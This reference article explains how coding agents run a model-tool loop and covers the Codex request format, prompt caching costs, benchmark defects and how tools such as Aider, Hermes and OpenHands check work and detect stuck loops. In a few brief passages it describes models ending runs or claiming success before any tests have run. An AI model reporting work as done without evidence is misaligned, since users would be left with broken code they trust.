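# The agent loop in coding tools: how a language model acts, reads the result and continues

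## From a single completion to a loop

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do programming work. It finds the relevant files in a project, changes them, runs the tests and reports back to the user. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are examples. The language model is the same kind that answers questions in a chat window, and on its own it can only produce text. The program therefore runs a loop in which it calls the model, carries out the action that the model's text requests, adds the result to the text, and calls the model again.

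### What a model does in one call

A language model continues text. In *How coding agents work*, Willison gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which the model will almost certainly continue with "mat". The model works on tokens, which are units of text, often a word or part of one, each with its own number. Willison's phrase is six tokens long. All the text that goes into one call is the context, and the text that comes out is a completion. A chat assistant works the same way. The chat software writes the conversation out as one long text that ends where the next reply should begin, and the model continues it. Many recent models write out some reasoning before the reply, but the reasoning and the reply are still one completion, and the model can't try anything and look at the result along the way.

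The model keeps nothing between calls, so when a user asks a follow-up question, the software has to send the entire conversation again. Since providers charge by the token, a long conversation costs more with every reply. The context window also limits how long the conversation can get. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) defines it as the maximum number of tokens a model can use for one call, input and output together.

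The model cannot act on a computer directly. It cannot open a file, and if a completion contains the sentence "I ran the tests and they pass", the model generated that sentence the same way it generates any other text.

### One request, answered twice

Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, describes a small teaching agent named Ark and ten practice tasks for it, set in a toy online shop. One task is to repair an off-by-one error in the product catalogue, which the shop displays page by page. Imagine a similar request: "Page 1 of the catalogue leaves out the first ten products. Please fix products.py." The user has not pasted in the file, which looks like this:

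```python
PAGE_SIZE = 10

def get_page(items, number):
    start = number * PAGE_SIZE
    return items[start:start + PAGE_SIZE]
```

Python counts positions in a list from 0, so page 1 ought to start at position 0. Here it starts at position 10.

A model that answers in a single completion sees only the request. Catalogue code is common, so the model might well return a working Python function named `paginate` that puts twenty products on each page. But the shop's pages hold ten products and the rest of its code calls `get_page`, so the catalogue still leaves out the first ten products after the user pastes in the new function. A more cautious model would ask to see the file. The user would then carry out the loop by hand, pasting in the file, trying the answer and copying back the error message.

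A program can do the fetching and trying instead. On the first call the model requests to read `products.py`, and the program puts the file's text into the context. On the second call the model requests an edit that changes `number` to `(number - 1)` in the formula. On the third it requests a run of the tests, and one fails because the sales report, which the user never mentioned, lists no products instead of ten. On the fourth call the model requests a search for `get_page` across the project. The search finds `reports.py`, where someone had worked around the old bug by requesting page 0. Under the corrected formula page 0 starts at position −10, and Python returns an empty list. The fifth call changes that 0 to a 1, the sixth runs the tests again, and they pass. On the seventh the model writes a short message to the user and requests nothing more, so the run ends.

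The loop gave the model two kinds of information here. Reading the file supplied the function's name and the page size. Running the tests revealed a consequence of the edit that was in neither the request nor the file, and without it the first edit would have fixed the catalogue and broken the report. A model could also have searched for other uses of `get_page` before editing, and then it would not have needed the failed test. The distinction matters because an agent can succeed on reading alone. In six of Ark's ten recorded runs, the model listed the files, read some of them and handed in its fix before the test suite ran, so it wrote those fixes without any test output.

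### The loop and its parts

Stripped of everything optional, the loop looks like this:

```
context = instructions + list of tools + user's request
repeat:
    reply = model(context)
    add reply to context
    if reply contains no tool call:
        show reply to the user and stop
    for each tool call in reply:
        observation = execute(tool call)
        add observation to context
    if the step limit is reached:
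        stop with an error
```

The program that runs these lines is called the harness, or in some papers a scaffold. A simple one takes a few dozen lines of code, according to Willison, and the central loop of Ark takes 18. A good harness takes much more work. Even in Ark, which has 1,471 lines in all, the file that checks and repairs the model's edits is longer than the file that contains the loop.

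A tool call is a structured request containing the name of a tool and the details it needs, such as "read file" and "products.py". The model writes the request, and the harness finds it in the reply and executes it, even though people naturally say that the model "ran the tests". Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Some tools run on the provider's servers instead of the user's machine, but ordinary software still runs them. Because the harness executes the requests, it can also refuse one, narrow it, or ask the user first. Ark lets the model ask for a test run but always uses the same command, and Ark applies no edit until the user approves. Claude Code's manual mode asks before file edits and shell commands, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

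A tool call returns an observation, which may be the contents of a file, the output of a command, a web page or an error message. The harness adds every observation to the context, including errors. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the outcome of the third call can affect the fourth only through this added text.

A step is one model call and the execution of any tool calls it contains. The catalogue repair took seven steps. A user turn is everything from the user's message to the model's final reply, and a trajectory is the full record of a run, with its reasoning, tool calls and observations in order. Bolin notes that Codex has to plan for the possibility that the model could make hundreds of tool calls in a single user turn, because the accumulated text can fill the context window. The alternation of reasoning, action and observation is often called ReAct, after a 2022 paper.

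The tools are ordinary. Ark has five: list files, read a file, search for text, run the tests, and finish. Larger harnesses offer more, but most everyday work is still reading, searching, editing, running commands and fetching web pages. Anthropic's *Tools reference* for Claude Code lists `Grep` for searching inside files, `Edit` for changing them and `Bash` for running shell commands, among many others. `Bash` can do much of what the other tools do, since shell commands can also read, search and change files.

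Codex stops the loop when a reply contains no tool call. Ark stops when the model calls the finish tool or after a fixed number of rounds. In both tools, the model's own output normally ends the run, and meeting the stop condition does not establish that the work is correct. Ark, using the model gpt-5.4-mini, solved eight of its ten tasks. In both failures, the code passed every test that the agent could see. One was a renaming that missed some occurrences of the old name, much like the forgotten `reports.py`, and only the hidden tests caught it. Valente ran each task once, so eight out of ten is a rough figure, but the two failures show that a run can end normally even when the code is wrong.

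### What the two benchmarks measure

Most measurements of coding agents use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring, and two of them come up constantly.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues (problem reports) from open-source Python projects on GitHub. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the repair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two groups of tests that the agent's final code must pass. The first group fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The second passes both before and after the fix, and checks that nothing else has broken. The agent sees neither group. The resolve rate is the share of issues for which the final code passes both. Because only the final code counts, a correct patch from one completion scores the same as one that took two hundred steps, so the benchmark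 can be used to compare the two approaches.

The word "Verified" refers to a screening in which 93 software developers checked 1,699 issues from the larger SWE-bench collection for vague descriptions and unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports faults that the screening missed. Reviewers rechecked 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently, and found material faults in 59.4% of the 138. One test requires a function with a particular name that the issue never mentions. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could also reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the issue texts, which means that their training data had included this material. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, although OpenAI's *Separating signal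 from noise* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also broken.

High scores on SWE-bench Verified are therefore weak evidence of skill. Comparing two harnesses that use the same model on the same issues is more reliable, though still imperfect. A model that can recall the fix benefits less from running the code, so leaked solutions would tend to make the loop look less useful than it is on new problems.

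Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of command-line work, from compiling programs and configuring systems to training models. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes version 2.0, which has 89 tasks. Each comes with a written instruction, a container (a sealed-off computing environment with its own files and programs), a set of tests and a reference solution. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* notes that the tests check the state of the container when the agent finishes. A single completion is at a heavy disadvantage because it would have to be a script that works the first time on a machine the model has never inspected.

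Terminal-Bench changes between versions, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, including one whose instructions specified one database language while its tests required another. The repairs, released as version 2.1, raised scores by up to 12 percentage points but barely changed the ranking of 19 agents. The next release introduced harder tasks. The Terminal-Bench team reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, running in Claude Code, scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0. Version 4.0 removed 8 tasks, repaired 19 and, according to the team, gave every task an eight-hour limit. The version in use in November 2026 was 4.1, with 66 tasks.

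On either benchmark, the score measures a model and a harness together. For this reason, Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results by pair, and the official SWE-bench site keeps a separate track, with only a shell, for comparing models directly. OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of issues, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness. The lowest score came from an early design built on retrieval, in which software looks up relevant text and places it in the context. Because harnesses on a public leaderboard differ in many ways at once, and GPT-4 is an old model, the gap is not a reliable measure of the loop's value.

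### What could settle the open questions

People agree on how the loop works but disagree about whether it is what makes a system an agent, although Willison treats tool calling as an agent's defining feature. It is also unclear how much a model gains from running code and reading the output, compared with being good enough to write the right code in the first place. The evidence on these two questions is of very different kinds.

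Source code is the firmest evidence because it shows exactly what a harness sends to the model and when it stops, but it cannot show whether any of this helps. Formal arguments from definitions and assumptions can prove that feedback must matter under certain conditions, but not that real programming tasks meet those conditions. The best evidence of cause and effect is a controlled experiment in which the same model attempts the same tasks with and without execution results, or with false ones. However, older experiments used weaker models, and their results may not apply to stronger ones.

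Trajectories show whether an agent changes course or repeats itself after a failed test, but not what the same model would have done without the test output. Training studies test whether practice inside the loop produces a better model, though separating the effect of the feedback from the effect of more training takes care. Records of deployed use cover ordinary work that no benchmark contains, but users choose which tasks to hand over and may accept incorrect changes. Incident reports show that a particular failure can happen outside the laboratory. They seldom include the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, so they don't provide a failure rate.

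## One run of the loop, message by message

Codex CLI is the version of Codex that runs in a terminal on the user's own computer, and OpenAI publishes its source code. Bolin, who works at OpenAI, describes what Codex sends and receives when a user types "Add an architecture diagram to the README.md". (README.md is the file that introduces a project to its readers.) Bolin's account dates from January 2026, and OpenAI has since changed how the text reaches its servers and, for its newest models, where some of the instructions go. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* describes the same loop and adds that the user can also end a run by cancelling it.

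### The first request

Codex reaches the model through the Responses API, OpenAI's interface for other programs. A request is a block of JSON, a plain-text format made up of named fields. Three fields supply most of what the model reads. The `instructions` field contains general directions for software work. The `tools` field describes the tools the model may request. The `input` field is a list of items, and the last item is the user's seven-word message.

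OpenAI's server arranges all this into one long text. At the start of a conversation it has these parts, in this order:

| | Part | Role | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System message | system | OpenAI's server |
| 2 | Tool definitions | none | Codex, the API and the user's own add-ons |
| 3 | Instructions for this model | set by the server | Codex, or a file that the user chooses |
| 4 | Permissions | developer | Codex |
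| 5 | Extra instructions (optional) | developer | The user's configuration file |
| 6 | Project and personal instructions (optional) | user | Files such as `AGENTS.md` |
| 7 | Environment | user | Codex |
| 8 | The request | user | The user |

An item's role indicates how much weight the model should give it. The system role carries the most weight, followed by developer, user and assistant, which is the role of the model's own messages. A role doesn't record who wrote the text. For example, Codex writes the environment item, which names the current folder and the type of shell, but gives it the user role.

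A tool definition is also text for the model to read. The one for `shell` gives the tool's name, a short description and the details a call can include, such as the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. Only the command is required. Bolin's example has three more tools: one for updating a plan, a web search that OpenAI provides, and a weather forecast from an MCP server. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting outside tools to an agent.

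The permissions item describes the sandbox, which limits the files a command can change and controls whether it can use the network. The item also includes instructions on when the model should ask the user before running something. The sandbox enforces the restrictions that the item only describes. It covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, so tools from MCP servers need their own safeguards.

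The project instructions come from several places, and the more specific ones appear later in the text. OpenAI's manual recommends `AGENTS.md` for facts such as how to build the project and run its tests. If two `AGENTS.md` files conflict, the one closer to the current folder takes precedence.

### The reply and the second request

The server sends the reply in small pieces as the model generates it, so Codex can show the user text before the reply is complete. Codex also collects the finished items, which it needs for the next request. In Bolin's example, the first reply contains a reasoning item and a function call, the API's name for this kind of tool call.

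The reasoning item has a short summary that Codex can display and an encrypted block that only OpenAI's server can decrypt. Codex stores the block and sends it back with the next request. OpenAI's guide to conversation state tells developers who manage the history themselves to send back every item from the reply. If the harness dropped the reasoning, the next request would include the model's call for the file but might not include the reason for it.

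The function call asks for the shell command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. Codex runs the command and records the result in an item of its own. Simplified, and with an invented identifier, the pair looks like this:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_41",
  "name": "shell",
  "arguments": "{\"command\": \"cat README.md\"}"
}
{
  "type": "function_call_output",
  "call_id": "call_41",
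  "output": "(the text of README.md)"
}
```

The shared `call_id` ties the observation to the request that produced it. This matters most when a reply contains several calls. Suppose the model asks to run two test files in one reply, and one passes while the other fails. If the harness attached the results to the wrong calls, the model would try to fix code that already works.

Codex now sends the second request, which contains everything from the first, unchanged and in the same order, followed by the reasoning item, the function call and its output. The model might then return a call to edit the file, and Codex would append that call and its output before sending the third request.

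In Bolin's example, the user turn ends with the message "I added a diagram to explain the client/server architecture." This message only reports the diagram, which is in the file. If the user replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed, Codex appends its own last message and the user's new one to the input, and a second user turn begins with the full record of the first included. In Codex, the whole conversation, with all its user turns, is called a thread.

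### The same exchange in Anthropic's format

Anthropic's Agent SDK is a software package that lets developers put Claude Code's loop into their own programs. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" through the loop. The model's first reply is a request to run the tests, and three fail. Its second is a request to read the source file and the test file. Its third contains requests for an edit and another test run, which the SDK carries out one after the other. All three tests now pass. The fourth reply contains only text, so the loop ends.

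The developer's program receives this run as a stream of messages. A `SystemMessage` opens the stream. It contains data about the session and is different from the system message at the start of a Codex prompt. An `AssistantMessage` contains the model's text and any tool calls. A `UserMessage` returns the tool results to the model, so here too "user" covers text that no user wrote. A `ResultMessage` closes the stream with the final text, the token count and the cost. A `success` label on it means only that the loop ended normally.

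The two companies use "turn" differently, which can mislead anyone comparing their documentation. Anthropic calls each pass through the loop a turn, so the example has four. Bolin uses the word for a whole user turn, and would count one.

In Anthropic's account, when the harness refuses a tool call, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result. The loop continues with that message as the observation, and the model typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

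### Why the history goes out again at every step

The model keeps nothing between calls, so the server that handles the twentieth call of a run needs the text of the first nineteen steps. In January 2026, Codex supplied that text by sending the complete history with every call.

Codex could instead have sent an identifier called `previous_response_id`, which the Responses API server would have used to look up the earlier conversation in its own storage. OpenAI's engineers chose not to use it, mainly because some customers have an agreement called Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI does not store their data. The encrypted reasoning block works under this agreement because the customer's computer holds the block and sends it with the next call, while OpenAI keeps only the key. Bolin concedes that the total JSON sent grows with the square of the number of calls, but running the model generally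 costs far more than sending text over a network.

That trade-off changed as models became faster. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) reports that GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 generated about 65 tokens a second, while OpenAI wanted its fast coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, to exceed 1,000. A 300-token reply takes between four and five seconds at the lower speed and under a third of a second at the higher one. The server's other work, such as checking each request and converting the entire history into tokens again, was easy to overlook when generation was slow, but it became the bottleneck for the fast model.

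OpenAI addressed this with a WebSocket, a connection that stays open throughout the run. The server keeps the conversation in memory while the connection lasts, and the harness sends only the new items along with `previous_response_id`. Most of Codex's traffic moved to this method soon after the method launched in the spring of 2026. OpenAI, which sells the service, has published two best-case figures for the speedup. Early users reported that their agents ran up to 40% faster, and *WebSocket mode* gives about the same maximum for runs with 20 or more tool calls.

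The WebSocket saves transmission and preparation but doesn't shorten the model's context. OpenAI's guide to conversation state says that OpenAI bills all the earlier input tokens in the chain even when the harness sends only an identifier. The harness must also keep its own copy of the history. For a Zero Data Retention customer, the server's copy exists only in memory, and if it is gone, the next request fails with an error. The harness then has to send the whole text, as Codex did in January.

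### Prompt caching

Processing the repeated text afresh each time would take a lot of computation. When a model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate values for every token and refers back to them when it processes later tokens. The values for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two requests begin with the same 10,000 tokens, the values for those tokens are the same, so the server can save them from the first request and reuse them in the second, which is called prompt caching. The model still generates new text from the saved values, so the reply can vary.

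The same dependence is why the match has to start at the first token and ends at the first difference. If one word changes near the beginning, the values for everything after it are out of date, even where the later text is identical. Codex therefore adds new material only at the end, so that each prompt is an exact prefix of the next.

Bolin lists several changes that break the match in the middle of a conversation. Changing the available tools breaks it because their definitions come second in the prompt, before almost everything else. Switching models has a similar effect because it replaces the instructions, which come third. Changing the sandbox settings, the approval mode or the current folder would also break it if Codex edited the earlier items that describe them.

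When OpenAI first added MCP support to Codex, Codex did not list the MCP tools in a consistent order. The tools and their descriptions stayed the same, but the changed order altered the text near the top of the request, so the cache missed. MCP servers can also cause cache misses legitimately, since the protocol allows them to announce a new list of tools at any time. If Codex acts on such an announcement late in a long conversation, the server running the model has to process most of that conversation again.

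Codex avoids this where it can by appending a correction. If the user moves to another folder partway through, Codex keeps the original environment item and adds a new one at the end. The context then contains two statements about the current folder, and the model has to go by the later one because the earlier one is no longer true. Codex handles changes to permissions the same way.

OpenAI's current guide to prompt caching applies this technique to other settings. A harness can forbid some tools for one request while leaving their definitions in place, and it can add newly discovered tools to the end of the context. For recent models, an appended item can also change how much reasoning the model does. Changing the main reasoning setting instead can rewrite OpenAI's hidden system message, which comes before everything else.

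A request can miss the cache even when its prefix exactly matches an earlier one. For GPT-5.6 and later models, the shared text must be at least 1,024 tokens long. OpenAI keeps the saved values for at least 30 minutes by default, so they may be gone if a developer returns after an hour. The values are also stored on particular machines, and a request sent to a different machine cannot use them. Compaction shortens the history by replacing old text with a summary, so the prefix no longer matches.

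One change since January is that, beginning with GPT-6.2, the server places the contents of the `instructions` field after the input instead of before it. A harness can now change those instructions between calls without disturbing the cached history, but OpenAI bills them at the full price on every call, even if they never change. A harness that sends long instructions that stay the same should put them in a developer message at the start of `input`, where the server can cache them. In January, Codex used the `instructions` field for this kind of material with GPT-5.2-era models.

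### What a run costs: an illustration

The growth of a run is simple to work out. Let *B* be the number of tokens in the first request and *g* the number that each step adds, counting the model's reply and the observation together. The first call sends *B* tokens, the second *B* + *g*, the third *B* + 2*g*, and the *n*th sends *B* + (*n* − 1)*g*. Added up, *n* calls send

*nB* + *g* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2

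input tokens. The final call contains each token of the history once, so the number of different tokens sent over the whole run is only *B* + (*n* − 1)*g*.

This example assumes *B* = 6,000 and *g* = 2,300, but real runs vary widely. The last column below gives the bill in full-price tokens, assuming that a repeated token costs a tenth of the normal price.

| Calls | Input tokens sent | New tokens | Bill with caching, in full-price tokens |
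|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 163,500 | 26,700 | about 40,000 |
| 20 | 557,000 | 49,700 | about 100,000 |
| 40 | 2,034,000 | 95,700 | about 290,000 |
| 100 | 11,985,000 | 233,700 | about 1,409,000 |

At 20 calls, 507,300 of the 557,000 tokens (91%) are repeats. The inputs are invented, but that share is realistic. OpenAI's caching guide describes one deployment of a tool-using agent in which the server found more than 90% of the input tokens in the cache. Twenty calls is also a plausible number for one run. Yu and Nathan write that Codex makes dozens of requests to fix a bug. InfoQ estimates that a single round of reading files, editing them and running tests takes 10 to 15 tool calls, with further rounds if the problem remains.

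Bolin writes that cache hits make the cost of running the model linear in the length of the conversation instead of quadratic. That fairly describes the computing work, since the server processes each new stretch of text once. The bill still grows faster than linearly, because OpenAI charges a low rate for every repeated token. Repeated tokens account for about half of the bill at 20 calls and 83% at 100 calls.

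The assumed discount of nine tenths is close to current prices, though it leaves something out. Mistral AI's *Prompt caching* gives a rate of 10% of the normal input price for cached tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the company's price list, has the same 10% for GPT-6 Astra and 5% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. But OpenAI also charges a quarter more than the normal price for new tokens that it saves to the cache. With that surcharge, the 20-call run costs as much as 112,900 full-price tokens on GPT-6 Astra and 87,500 on GPT-6.2 Astra. In dollars, for input only:

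| Model | Normal input, per million tokens | Cached | Saved to cache | 20 calls without caching | 20 calls with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $12.50 | $5.57 | $1.13 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $10.00 | $4.46 | $0.70 |

Output tokens cost extra. If the model wrote 300 of the 2,300 tokens in each step, 20 calls would produce 6,000 output tokens, which would cost 24 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra.

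These prices show why OpenAI's engineers worry about small changes near the top of the prompt. If a tool definition changes at the last call of an otherwise perfect 20-call run on GPT-6.2 Astra, the server has to reprocess 47,400 tokens that it could have reused, which adds about 46 cents to a 70-cent bill. If the tools came in a different order on every call, as could happen with the MCP bug, the input would cost about $5.57. That is more than the run would cost with no caching at all, because the harness would pay the surcharge on every call for saved values that it never used. The new position of the `instructions` field also affects the bill, which would rise from $0.70 to about $1.13 if half of the 6,000 starting tokens were in that field.

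An observation also adds to the cost of every later call. If the third step of the 20-call run prints a 2,000-token test log, the log is part of the input to all 17 remaining calls, for a total of 34,000 tokens. On GPT-6.2 Astra with caching, OpenAI would charge the same for these as for about 4,100 full-price tokens. Without caching, the log would cost eight times as much. Either way, it would take up 2,000 tokens of the context window.

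## How coding tools differ in building the loop

Nearly all coding tools are built around the same loop, but they differ in what chooses the next action, which tool calls run at the same time, what the harness checks before a run ends, and how raw output becomes an observation. Reading the source code is the surest way to identify these differences, and two studies did so in 2026.

### Two studies of source code

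*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven tools, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, about four million lines in all. Most of the code dates from July 2026, and the study also compares eight of the tools with copies from April. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the code of thirteen open-source agents, some of them everyday tools and others research systems built for SWE-bench. Six tools appear in both studies.

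Rombaut worked alone, using language models to help navigate the code, and recorded a file and line number for each claim so that others could check it. Rombaut later rechecked 296 claims, confirming 267, correcting 19 (mostly wrong line numbers) and accepting the other 10 as minor simplifications. The classifications therefore still rest on one reader's judgement.

The evidence on Claude Code is weaker. Rombaut left it out because Anthropic distributes it only in compiled form. Barbaste and colleagues read a copy of the source that circulated publicly in March 2026, and they call this the weakest part of their study because others cannot easily reproduce it. Anthropic has changed the program considerably since then. The other tools also change quickly, and by July the team had to revise three of its April conclusions. Counts of tools and features went out of date within weeks, but the basic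 structure of the loops stayed the same.

Neither study measured performance, so neither can show that one design works better than another. But reading the code can show whether a feature exists. In OpenCode, a popular open-source agent, the edit tool's description states that an edit will fail unless the model has read the file first, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that tracks which files the model has read.

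### The smallest working loop

The simplest harness in either study is mini-SWE-agent, which the team behind the research agent SWE-agent wrote as a minimal baseline. Its core is about 100 lines of Python around a `while` loop, and its only tool is the `bash` shell. The model reads a file by printing it and edits it with text-processing commands. Each command runs in a new shell, so changing folders affects only that command. To run tests in a folder named `shop`, the model has to write `cd shop && pytest` every time.

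The harness runs commands one after another and never shortens the history. If the history outgrows the context window, the agent crashes, according to Rombaut. The early version picked commands out of the model's ordinary text instead of using the provider's format for tool calls, as Gulati (2025) observed in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*. When a reply is malformed, the harness adds a message to the history and calls the model again. That could go on forever, so newer versions stop after a set number of malformed replies in a row. They also limit steps, cost and running time.

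In spring 2026, mini-SWE-agent's developers reported that it resolved at least 74% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, while the figure for Codex was 69.1%. The two runs used different models and settings, so the gap does not show that mini-SWE-agent's smaller harness is better. But a model can evidently fix many of these issues with only a shell and a short loop.

Most of the code in larger tools is for things other than the loop. Codex has about 1.1 million lines of code, including plugins, a voice interface and sandboxes for three operating systems. Excluding tests, about three-fifths of OpenCode's code is for its terminal, web and desktop interfaces and its developer kit. Each tool still has its own loop. Barbaste and colleagues searched all eleven tools for general-purpose agent frameworks such as LangChain and found none in the code that runs the agent.

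### From fixed pipeline to tree search

mini-SWE-agent leaves every choice of action to the model. Rombaut arranges the thirteen agents by how freely they can explore, from a fixed sequence of scripts to a search through many possible runs:

| Structure | Agents | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | Agentless | Ten stages in a set order, with no feedback from one stage to an earlier one |
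| User-driven loop | Aider | The user chooses the files, and the harness checks the edits and asks for repairs |
| ReAct loop | SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Cline, OpenCode | The model chooses each action after seeing the last result |
| Phased loop | AutoCodeRover, Prometheus | The harness moves the work through stages with different tools |
| Depth-first tree search | DARS-Agent | The model proposes several actions at certain points, and a critic picks one |
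| Monte Carlo tree search | Moatless Tools | Scores from later steps guide which branch to explore next |

Unlike a single run, a tree search may try two different edits from the same starting point, so it must undo the first before trying the second. DARS-Agent resets its container and repeats every action up to the branch, so branching after 30 actions means running 30 commands again. Moatless Tools keeps its edits in memory instead of writing them to disk, so it can copy the state at any point and continue from there.

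DARS-Agent and Moatless Tools also choose branches differently. In DARS-Agent, a language model picks one of the proposed actions, and later results do not change that choice. Moatless Tools scores each state from −100 to +100 and passes the score back to the earlier states that led to it, so a branch that looked promising can become less likely to be chosen if its later steps go badly. Moatless Tools uses the same component to carry out each step under an ordinary loop or a tree search, so a developer can switch between the two in the settings.

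An agent can fit more than one row of the table. Rombaut identifies five patterns: ReAct, generating code and repairing it after a failed test, planning before acting, making several attempts, and tree search. All but two of the thirteen agents, Agentless and mini-SWE-agent, combine at least two of these patterns. SWE-agent, for example, can make several complete attempts at an issue, each with its own ReAct loop, and have a reviewing model choose the best one. The count depends on what Rombaut treated as a separate pattern. Seven of the thirteen agents are mainly ReAct loops, so the count doesn't mean that elaborate searches are common.

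Combining feedback with repeated attempts makes it harder to measure how much the feedback helps. An agent can recover from a bad patch by reading the error and changing the code, or by writing a new patch from scratch and choosing between the two. Only the first method uses the execution result to write better code. If SWE-agent solves more issues with five attempts than with one, some of the gain may come from having more chances.

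### Several tool calls in one reply

A model can request several tool calls in one reply, which the harness must run either at the same time or one after another. Reads can safely run at the same time, but an edit can interfere with a read of the same file. In Claude Code, a tool's definition can mark it as safe to run alongside others, and the harness treats unmarked tools as unsafe. File reads and searches are marked as safe, while edits and shell commands are not.

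Suppose a model replies with calls to read `products.py`, read `reports.py`, edit `products.py` and read `products.py` again. Claude Code runs the first two reads together, then the edit alone, then the last read, which returns the edited file. The same rule keeps an edit and a test run in order when both are in one reply. The rule can be too strict, since it makes a shell command that only prints the date wait just as it would one that deletes files.

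Other tools have finer rules for which calls can run at the same time. OpenHands, an open-source agent, can lock the file, terminal or browser that a call needs, so that only calls using the same one have to wait, but by default it runs one call at a time. Gemini CLI always runs edits in sequence and gives every tool a `wait_for_previous` setting, which lets the model make any other call wait for earlier ones too. Pi, a deliberately small open-source agent, runs calls in parallel by default but queues edits to the same file.

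Pi also guards against replies cut off by the length limit. A request to write a file might look valid even though the second half of the file's text is missing, so Pi runs none of the tool calls in such a reply and returns them all as failed.

Putting several tool calls in one reply saves model calls, even if the harness runs the tools one by one. Three reads in one reply need one further model call to continue, whereas three reads in separate replies need three. But the model has to choose all the tool calls before it sees any of the results. This works well for reading three files whose names it already knows, and badly when the first file would have shown that the other two were irrelevant.

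### Checks that the harness starts itself

In a plain ReAct loop, tests run only if the model outputs a command to run them. In Aider, one of the oldest open-source coding tools, the harness does the checking. The user adds files to the conversation, and the model has no tools. It writes its edits as specially formatted text, which Aider applies to the files. Aider then looks for lint errors, which are mistakes that a program can find without running the code. For Python, it checks the syntax, tries to compile the file and runs the checker flake8. It also looks for failed tests and for mentions of files that the user has not added.

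If Aider finds a problem, it calls the model again with the error and, for lint errors, the surrounding code. By default, it does this up to three times before returning control to the user. The model receives feedback on its edits without choosing an action. Aider is a useful case in the dispute over what makes a system an agent because it has a loop and execution results but leaves most decisions to the user and the harness.

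Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, checks at the end of the run instead. When a reply contains no tool call, but the model changed code files during the user turn and there is no fresh evidence that the changes work, the harness makes the model continue rather than accepting the reply as final. In the catalogue example from the start of this reference, a model that reported success right after changing the formula would have to continue, and would find the broken sales report if it then ran the tests.

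This rule would also have applied to the six Ark runs in which the model submitted its fix before the tests ran. It would not have prevented either of Ark's two failures, because the visible tests passed in both. Checking once at the end takes less work than checking after every edit, but by then the model may have built further changes on a mistake.

OpenHands offers an outer loop with a broader check. When the user sets a goal, a language model reads the record of each finished run and decides whether the agent has met the goal. If not, the harness sends the agent a new prompt. This check can catch an unfinished task even when the task has no test, but its accuracy depends on the judging model and the record it reads.

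### When to stop a run that is stuck

An agent can also fail to stop. A model may repeat a command that has already failed, or switch back and forth between two edits. The table shows how eight of the tools in the study by Barbaste and colleagues end a run and respond to repetition:

| Tool | What ends a run | Response to repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Codex | A reply with no tool call | No automatic detection |
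| Pi | A reply with no tool call | None, by design |
| mini-SWE-agent | An exit message or a limit | Stops after repeated malformed replies |
| Gemini CLI | A reply with no tool call, or 100 steps | Stops on exact repeats and later has a model check |
| OpenHands | A "finished" state | Looks for five patterns |
| OpenCode | A reply with no tool call | Asks the user after three identical calls |
| Hermes | An accepted final reply, or about 90 steps | Adds warnings to the results |

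Gemini CLI computes a short fingerprint of each tool call and stops the run after five identical fingerprints. It also stops after ten identical pieces of text. These checks take little compute, but they miss repeated commands that differ by even one character. After 30 steps in a user turn, Gemini CLI therefore also uses a language model to check for loops from time to time. This check can recognise repeated attempts at the same failed idea, even when the wording changes, but it requires extra model calls.

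OpenHands checks for patterns that suggest an agent is stuck in a loop: the same action with the same observation, the same action with repeated errors, a model that keeps sending messages without acting, two alternating patterns, and repeated errors from a full context window. Comparing the observation as well as the action helps avoid false alarms. For example, an agent waiting for a long build may run the same status command ten times and get a different percentage each time, which shows that the build is progressing.

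OpenCode asks the user for permission to continue after three identical tool calls in a row, much as it would before a risky command. Hermes warns the model after two identical failures. Its rule for stopping the run after eight is off by default, so the model gets a chance to correct itself. The differences reflect how much each tool relies on the model and whether a person is likely to be watching. Neither study tested how often the rules catch a real loop or interrupt useful work.

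### How results become observations

A file, a running program and a web page are not yet text that a model can use. The harness decides what to include, how to label it and how much to leave out. Barbaste and colleagues wrote a small example harness of about 90 lines that makes these decisions easy to see. It isn't one of the eleven tools, but it uses common techniques. If it reads the catalogue file, the model receives this:

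```
   1: PAGE_SIZE = 10
   2: 
   3: def get_page(items, number):
   4:     start = number * PAGE_SIZE
   5:     return items[start:start + PAGE_SIZE]
```

The line numbers are not in the file. They help the model match an error message to a line and request part of a long file. The example harness returns at most 2,000 lines at a time. A small bug makes it number every excerpt from 1, even one that begins further down the file, so the model would see the wrong line numbers.

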